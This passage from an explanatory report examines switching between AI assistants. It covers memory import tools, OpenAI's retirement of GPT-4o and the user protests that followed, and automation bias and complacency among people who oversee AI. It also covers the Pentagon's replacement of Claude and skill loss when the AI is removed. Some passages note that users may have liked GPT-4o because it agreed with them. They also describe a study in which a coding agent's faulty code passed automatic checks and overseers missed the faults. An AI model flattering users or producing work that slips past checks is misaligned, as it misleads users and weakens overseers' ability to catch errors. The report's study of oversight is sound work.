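Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes how to transfer an old assistant's memory of a user to Claude. The user copies a ready-made request into her old assistant for a list of everything it has stored or learned about her, including her instructions about style, personal details, projects, tools, and any corrections she has made. The request includes instructions to keep her own words where possible, leave nothing out, and confirm whether the list is complete. She then pastes the answer into Claude's settings, and Claude saves the key information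 as separate entries that she can check.

Google's tool does the same for memory and can also import whole conversations. Sanglaji (2026) explains in *Make the switch* that users can search their old conversations in Gemini and continue them there. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users download their history from ChatGPT or Claude as a compressed file and then upload it. Each file can be up to 5 gigabytes, and the process may take up to a day.

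| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and facts about the user | Yes, by copying and pasting | Yes, by copying and pasting |
| Past conversations | Only what the old assistant includes in its list | Yes, by uploading a file |
| Stated limits | May drop personal details unrelated to work, and may not import everything successfully | An interrupted upload may bring over only some conversations |
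| Accounts | Free and paid, including company plans | Personal accounts of adults only |

Claude's tool might disappoint the man with the birds because Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work. It may discard what he most wanted to keep, although he could add it by hand. A list written by the old assistant may also leave things out or get them wrong, and a user who has forgotten what she told it over two years would have trouble noticing. Uploading full conversations avoids much of that problem but reduces privacy. Google says it uses imported conversations to improve its services, including by training AI models. Zou's survey estimated that people would pay about $3 a month to keep their conversations out of training and about $11 to keep human reviewers from reading them.

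Neither tool can transfer the user's knowledge of where an assistant goes wrong. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". That may be true of what Claude knows about the user, but the user knows as little about Claude's mistakes as any other beginner. The analyst who predicts late deliveries could import her reporting style and her list of suppliers, but she would still have to learn that the new adviser makes more mistakes on domestic orders. The tools also don't set up connections to a company's files or other software, and an emotional attachment to the old assistant may not carry over.

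No published study appears to have measured whether these tools make people more likely to switch. The rise in Gemini's popularity between February and July 2026 overlaps with the launch of Google's tool, but Google's models, prices or advertising could have attracted people during the same months.

Google's staggered release of the tool may allow a better estimate. Google initially excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* later announced the tool for British users. Researchers could compare how many people moved to Gemini in Britain and in countries still waiting, before and after that date. However, the British launch included other personalization features, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the tool and those features.

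Google or Anthropic could test more clearly whether stored data keeps people from switching by showing the import option prominently to a random half of new users. Three months later, the company could ask both halves which assistant they mainly used. If the half shown the option were much more likely to have changed their main assistant, the difficulty of moving stored data had been keeping many people from switching. A small difference would suggest that most people stay for other reasons, or that imports leave out too much of what they value.

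## The withdrawal of GPT-4o as a case

Import tools help people who have already decided to leave. In August 2025, OpenAI imposed a switch on its customers by replacing GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. The protests that followed are the best-documented reaction to losing an AI system that people wanted to keep, although many of the protesters used GPT-4o more as a companion than as an adviser.

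### What happened

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that users got no notice period and that their old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented the change as a convenience, because ChatGPT would now pick the right model for each task.

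A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users on Reddit that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. By 12 August it had returned to all paid plans, but not to the free plan, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. In late September, a second dispute began when OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

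On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said it had restored the model in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth, but it believed its newer models now met those needs. It also said business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose). Developers can still connect their own software to GPT-4o, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends on 14 January 2027.

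The campaign to keep GPT-4o continued after OpenAI withdrew it. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported 23,930 signatures on a petition to keep the model. By then, some supporters were asking only that OpenAI not delete the model.

### How many people still chose it

OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, a figure that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also cited in a report on the users' revolt. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If OpenAI's percentage refers to a total of that size, about 700,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day.

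The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. Free users could not select it, so if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. A daily count also misses most people who used it once a week. Protesters also said that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 for months, and that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

Even so, most subscribers apparently accepted the new default. GPT-4o had previously been the default, and Willison notes that many people found ChatGPT's list of models confusing and stuck with it, missing a year of improvements. Some of GPT-4o's earlier popularity was therefore choice inertia, which OpenAI could redirect by changing the default. The people who kept selecting GPT-4o after August are more interesting because they had to make an effort to keep using it.

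### What the protesters wrote

Three studies analyzed public posts about the change. They recorded what people wrote about losing GPT-4o, not whether anyone turned down a better adviser.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of them. Two people coded every post for ten kinds of dependence. About 27% of posts expressed relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed practical dependence, including 6% that expressed both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the ten codes.

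Some users described learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its output. One who ran a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. But the 13% overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were coded for productivity, and one was coded for relying on GPT-4o to make decisions. Most of the others in this group seem to have been coded for feeling valued and understood, which sounds more like attachment.

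Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the retired model, to classify the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret.

| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and trust in the company | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
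| Organizing the campaign | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o's distinctive value | 9.5% |
| Changes to the model's behavior while in service | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled the replacement | 6.7% |
| Alternatives and ways of moving to them | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each post could be counted under up to two reasons. Of those posts, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way GPT-4o responded, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. Only 11% mentioned personalized support or a history of working together, the category closest to the learned skill and stored data that make most advisers hard to leave. These figures are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, comparing the AI models' judgments with one person's on 200 posts.

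Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, searched for the model's name instead of the campaign's hashtag and analysed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, mostly on X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users were more likely to see the change as the loss of a relationship. The coding method probably widened the gap. Naito and an AI model each coded the posts, ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category, and the two disagreed over ambiguous emotional tone more often in the Japanese posts. The two groups of users may also have used ChatGPT for different things.

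None of these percentages describes ChatGPT's users in general, because people who were upset had more reason to post than people who barely noticed the change. If a million people miss GPT-4o and one in 200 of them posts about it on X, there will be 5,000 unhappy posters. There will also be 5,000 if ten million people miss it and one in 2,000 posts, so we can't tell from the posts how many people miss it. Similarly, there were few posts about alternatives because someone who had happily moved to Claude had little reason to keep using #keep4o.

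### Did the newer models lose empathy?

Many protesters complained that the newer models had less empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim on GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI. Each model completed each ten-message conversation five times. Another AI system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including the three below. Crisis detection means noticing that the user may be in danger, and advice safety means avoiding harmful advice or advice that only a professional should give.

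| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, while the other two changes were statistically reliable. The gap in crisis detection was much larger at some moments than on average. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described their distress, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

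This is reasonable evidence against a large drop in empathy, but it does not show that users lost nothing. No people rated the replies, and the scoring system belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded. Every model also scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. The test did not measure humor, creativity or tone, and the imaginary users had no shared history with the models.

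Keeman and Keeman also did not test the models that replaced GPT-4o for most protesters, which were GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 by February. The GPT-4o they tested may have differed from the one people missed because, according to Wu, OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the last version used in ChatGPT.

A blind test with real users would be more informative. Researchers could copy a former GPT-4o user's instructions and history into both GPT-4o and a current model, then let her talk to each for a week without knowing which was which. If she consistently preferred GPT-4o, that would show she had lost something she could recognize without being told the model's name. Researchers would have to run the test before developers lose access to GPT-4o in January.

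### Weighing the explanations

GPT-5 was the better adviser on facts. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI's estimate that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. But factual accuracy matters less to someone who wants a partner for writing fiction. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative work and emotional nuance, and found GPT-5 different enough to affect the work. If GPT-5 was worse for her purposes, she could prefer GPT-4o without any bias or switching cost. But some users may have liked GPT-4o because it agreed with them. In the Oxford experiments with computerized advisers, people who got no feedback also leaned toward the adviser that agreed with them more.

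Losing GPT-4o in August disrupted people's workflows because nobody had time to test GPT-5 first. Such disruption should shrink as people learn the new model, and subscribers had six more months with both, but the number of posts still peaked around the February retirement. Some people may have put off moving their work because OpenAI gave no retirement date until January, but the need for more time cannot explain a campaign that was still active in October. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how organizations can reduce this disruption by temporarily keeping access to some older models while they adapt.

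Attachment fits the posts and their persistence better. Whether it counts as a switching cost depends on what the user misses. If she misses GPT-4o's warmth, she misses part of the product's quality, which a newcomer might have enjoyed just as much. Losing a companion she has known for a year is a switching cost, because only someone with that history can lose it. Lai quotes a user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Copying Rui's history into GPT-5 would not have helped this person. More of the relationship could move for some users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed. Lai describes research on the closure in which these users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

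The break-even calculation can include emotional loss. Suppose a new model is worth $5 a month more to a user than her old one, and she would pay $30 to avoid the distress of leaving the old one. Changing is worthwhile if she will use the new model for more than six months. But if she grows attached to each new model and has to leave it before six months are up, she goes through the same distress every time and never breaks even.

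That is not far from OpenAI's recent pace. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that by late November the company had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and the model's fans were calling the replacement inferior. Since people also protested over a model that had been out for less than five months, GPT-4o's warmth is unlikely to fully explain these reactions.

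People may also have objected to losing the choice itself. Psychologists call the urge to resist losing a freedom "reactance". In Lai's study, 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. This evidence is weak because it rests on 31 posts that a computer found by matching phrases. A broader version of the search missed about nine in ten of the posts in which human coders saw a loss of choice. The two sets of phrases also overlap in meaning, since "removed without consent" counted as a sign of coercion and "consent" counted as a sign of a rights claim.

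Notice alone did not prevent protest. The February retirement came with two weeks' warning and drew more posts than the sudden removal in August. The warning may even have given people time to organize. OpenAI has since given more notice, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. But both models had few users, so a quieter reaction would not prove that the extra time helped.

Status quo bias may have contributed to the protests, but the case does not isolate its effect, because most protesters had used GPT-4o for much longer than GPT-5 and many had good reasons to like it.

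### Forced and voluntary change

Someone who declines a new adviser still has the old one, but on 7 August ChatGPT's users lost the option to keep GPT-4o. A user who protested against losing GPT-4o might still have accepted GPT-5 as an addition. The petition asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, not to withdraw GPT-5.

Conversely, someone who accepted GPT-5 without complaint might have ignored it for years if OpenAI had only added it to the list of models. A forced change can help such people by making them try a model they would never have explored, but it can hurt people who had good reasons to stay. The amount of protest is therefore a poor guide to whether a withdrawal did more good than harm. This also matters when a company has to withdraw an unsafe model.

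The six months after GPT-4o returned come closest to a voluntary choice, because subscribers could use either model. To measure retention, OpenAI could use its records to group subscribers who had used GPT-4o heavily before August by how long they had used it, then count how many in each group were still choosing it in January. Subscribers who joined after the launch of GPT-5 would show how attractive GPT-4o was to people with no history of using it. If long-standing users chose it much more often than newcomers who used ChatGPT for similar things, their history with it was keeping them there, whether through attachment, learned skill or bias.

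OpenAI could also use the records to help estimate the loss in money. Free users could get GPT-4o back only by paying, and the cheapest individual plan cost $20 a month. OpenAI could count how many former free users subscribed in the weeks after the model returned and then used it almost exclusively.

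## Consequences for human oversight

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o with a single decision because it ran the model itself. Removal is usually harder for an organization that depends on someone else's AI adviser, and the organization must first realize that the adviser is no longer good enough. Its staff have three oversight tasks: catching individual errors, deciding whether to keep the adviser, and removing it if not. The analyst catches errors by phoning suppliers, her manager decides whether to renew the contract, and her company's IT department would disconnect the system. Long use can affect all three tasks, but most research measures only how well people catch errors.

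### Catching errors

A supervisor who knows an adviser well knows where to look for its mistakes, as the analyst does with overseas orders. But long use can also lead people to check its advice less.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two causes of poor checking, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is watching a system less closely than it needs, and it appears when other work competes for a person's attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, as when the analyst overlooks a late order because the adviser didn't flag it, and errors of commission, as when she buys backup stock because the adviser wrongly predicted a delay. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training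 or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Their review predates modern AI advisers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer tools. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

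| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reading mammograms helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show whether starting with them made the radiologists less careful.

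*Bias in the Loop* had 2,784 participants check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Whether the AI's first three tables were all correct or all contained errors made no meaningful difference to how well participants did. But three tables is a very short track record, and people may take much longer to become less vigilant.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks because of a fault in two others, and passed them despite a fault in the remaining two. The instructions included a warning that code could pass the checks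 and still be wrong.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, but previous experience with AI agents made no reliable difference. Overseers therefore seem to need skill in the work they oversee, and general experience with AI may not replace it. The experiment does not show whether long experience with one particular agent would help, because the researchers set up the agent for the study.

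Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the task right after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though the second figure is based on only six people.

Anthropic studied usage records from Claude Code, its coding agent, according to The Decoder. New users let the agent work without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong, which is good oversight only if they notice the problems.

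According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This rate could reflect automation bias or good judgment, since a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Researchers could distinguish the two by inserting harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse.

### Deciding whether to keep the adviser

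A manager who reviews an AI adviser after two years has plenty of evidence, but it may come from staff who check the adviser's work less than they used to. Suppose the adviser consistently makes 100 errors per 1,000 decisions, and staff catch and record 60 of them in the first month but only 30 two years later. The recorded error rate would halve even though the adviser was no more accurate.

The manager then carefully tests a rival and finds that it makes 60 errors per 1,000. The rival looks twice as bad as the current adviser, although it actually makes 40% fewer errors. She could keep the worse adviser without any status quo bias, because she is comparing a full count of one system's errors with a partial count of the other's. Asking staff how carefully they check might not help, given how confident the programmers were about faulty code. She needs someone to score a random sample of the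 current adviser's decisions as thoroughly as the rival's.

The work can also change. If the analyst's suppliers start using a different shipping route, an adviser trained on the old routes may become less accurate, a problem engineers call concept drift. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that the US Defense Department had no system for periodically checking its AI systems for drift. The report called for regular audits, a record of each system's unexpected behavior, and a map of the other work that depends on it. The map would also help people remove a system by showing in advance what else would stop working.

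### What the EU AI Act requires

European law deals with some of these problems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

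- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

For remote biometric identification, which could include matching faces in camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

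Most of these requirements concern catching errors. Article 14 does not require anyone to compare the system with alternatives or keep a substitute ready, so an overseer could have every power on the list and still be unable to manage without the system for more than a day.

It is also unclear how much the requirement to remain aware of automation bias will achieve, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions cannot prevent the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for judging whether overseers recognize the bias or whether oversight is effective. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act does too little about design and context as causes of the bias because it focuses on providers.

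*Bias in the Loop* gives an example of how a task's design can lead people to accept errors. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A company that makes its staff fill in a long form for each error will probably hear about fewer errors, however well its staff understand automation bias.

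### Removing an adviser: the Pentagon and Claude

A manager who decides to replace an AI adviser may find that her staff depend on it, that no substitute is ready, or that users resist the change. The US Defense Department faced all three problems when it dropped Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. PBS reports that President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using the company's products at once but gave the Pentagon six months to do so, because some military platforms already had them built in.

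Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. In February, an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that it would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were behind in specialized government uses.

Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives, and that some were deliberately slow to replace it. People went back to using Microsoft Excel for some of the work Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built. The software company Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

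Some of the delay was rational. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, expecting a settlement before the deadline. If there had been one, an agency that switched quickly would have paid to leave Claude and then paid again to return. No settlement came, and Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its appeal in September.

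The replacement took about seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Mid-March | The Pentagon's AI chief says it will take more than a month to start moving |
| Early June | The department is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| 10 September | About 90% of the work has moved, and Maven moved months earlier |
| 5 October | The department has reportedly stopped using Claude |

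The March estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the June tests from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), and the September figure from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The date of the final report, originally from the BBC, appears in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). 정 adds that the department had planned to finish by the end of August and was late because so many systems contained Claude.

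The order therefore worked, but more than a month late, in an organization where people could fear for their careers if they disobeyed. A company whose managers have less authority might take much longer. But the whole replacement took less time than the contractor had predicted for certification alone. Either the prediction was too pessimistic or the department shortened its usual checks, and the news reports don't show which.

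They also give no error rates or output figures, so nobody outside the department can estimate the transition loss. Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Both men had reasons to present the move as a success, and users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude. But Michael could be right, since people in the experiments with human and algorithmic advisers often changed their initial preference once they had tried both.

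This withdrawal was forced, and many of the staff believed the replacement was worse. The case is therefore weak evidence that people turn down better advisers, though it is good evidence of how long it takes to remove an adviser.

### When the fallback is a person

The Pentagon's staff could return to Excel for some of their work, but people who have relied on an adviser for a long time may have become worse at working without it. The ASCO Post describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began regularly using AI to look for growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterward.

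The fall in detection would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected growth in every 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Because the study compared two periods, other changes between them could explain part of the difference.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain how to measure such effects in a randomized trial. They define four effects by comparing people with different histories. In this invented example, the outcome is how many of 100 decisions people get right on a given day.

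| History of using the adviser | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never | 70 |
| For the first time today | 80 |
| Every day, including today | 76 |
| Every day until yesterday, but not today | 65 |

Immediate effect = 80 − 70 = 10

Habituation effect = 76 − 80 = −4

Global effect = 76 − 70 = 6

Skilling effect = 65 − 70 = −5

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An ordinary trial that compares people who have the adviser with people who don't would measure only the gain of 6. A manager who then removed the adviser would lose 11 right decisions per 100, rather than the 6 she might expect from the trial, because her staff now do worse alone than if they had never used it.

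A trial that measured all four effects would give some people the adviser throughout, give others no adviser, and have the rest start or stop using it on different dates. Few trials come close to this design. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes over repeated use. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams and also called for research that follows teams over time.

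Wang and Baiocchi assume that the adviser never changes. To study replacement, researchers could add a group that switches advisers partway through and compare it with people who start with the second adviser. If the group that switched did worse, old habits would be a likely cause.

### Why a proven adviser can be safer

Replacing an adviser can also weaken oversight. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that installing a different model is simple, but retraining the people who relied on the old one takes longer. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that automation bias would rise slightly at first, because people would check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users would be most at risk. This was a prediction, but it fits the Marvin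 experiment, in which an update with new kinds of mistakes lowered scores.

Changing advisers frequently would make oversight worse. If people need a month to learn where an adviser fails, a team that changes advisers every three months spends a third of its time supervising a system it doesn't yet understand, compared with a twelfth for a team that changes once a year.

A long record is also better evidence about rare disasters. If an adviser has handled n cases without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious failure is below about 3/n. After 10,000 cases, that limit is 3 in 10,000. A rival that had no serious failures in a trial of 300 cases could still fail seriously in almost 1 case in 100. A hospital might reasonably keep an adviser that makes more small mistakes than its rival if it can't yet rule out that the rival makes more fatal ones.

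This calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed a serious failure, which is doubtful if staff have become complacent. It also assumes that neither the cases nor the adviser has changed. If the provider updates the adviser every few months, much of its record belongs to earlier versions. Preferring a proven adviser therefore protects safety only while its record is still valid, and does not justify keeping one with a known serious fault.

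### Measures and their evidence

Testing a rival on the same cases as the current adviser would let a company build the rival's record without risk. Wang and Baiocchi describe "silent" deployment, in which a system makes recommendations that researchers record but decision-makers don't see. There is reasonable evidence that people use such records when they get them. In the Oxford experiments with two advisers, most people chose the more accurate one if they received outcome feedback. But those participants had no long history with either adviser, so the effect on long-time users is still uncertain.

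Seeing scores may also improve people's checking. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had actually performed, and the share of hidden faults the participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. All the participants saw their results, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

One proposal is to schedule reviews by someone who did not choose the adviser. It is based on memory experiments in which people who were assigned an option did not misremember it in its favor. The reviewer's attitude may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they weren't just flagging everything. But the researchers measured skepticism rather than assigning it, and a skeptic who is good at finding errors might still be too eager to replace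 a good adviser.

Running the old and new advisers side by side should reduce the transition loss. For the analyst, the two would disagree on only 40 domestic orders per 1,000 orders, the same 40 she would get wrong by switching at once. She can phone those suppliers, keep phoning the overseas ones, and make no mistakes while she learns where the new adviser fails. This requires 40 more calls per 1,000 orders and a second subscription.

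She can't assume the advisers are right when they agree, though. Both are wrong about the same 20 overseas orders, and she would miss those errors if she phoned only when the advisers disagreed. That figure comes from an invented case, and a real pair of advisers might share many more mistakes.

Notice before withdrawal gives people time to prepare, but they may not use it. The Pentagon had six months and still finished late, partly because some people were waiting for the dispute to end. OpenAI's two weeks' notice did not prevent protests over GPT-4o. Neither case shows what would have happened without notice. This is also only a proposal, but a company could make the time more useful by requiring each department to move a fixed share of its work every month.

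The Pentagon's experience supports keeping a substitute ready. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because the company might have fallen behind its rivals. One case is not enough to estimate how much time a ready substitute would have saved, but finding, testing and approving one took up much of the seven months.

A substitute adviser that nobody uses may not work when the company needs it. A team that makes 20 decisions a day could send two of them to a second adviser. In a year of 250 working days, that would give it 500 scored decisions, slightly more than the 470 needed to tell an adviser with 85% accuracy from an established standard of 80%. If the second adviser were five percentage points less accurate, the team would lose about 25 correct decisions a year, a small loss compared with the benefit of knowing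 how to use that adviser.

Where the fallback is a person, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes rotating overseers, training them to recognize fatigue, and preserving their skill at the work. It bases these proposals on earlier research and does not test them. The Polish study suggests that preserving skill may take more than occasional practice. After their centers adopted AI, the doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without it, and they found fewer growths in those procedures.
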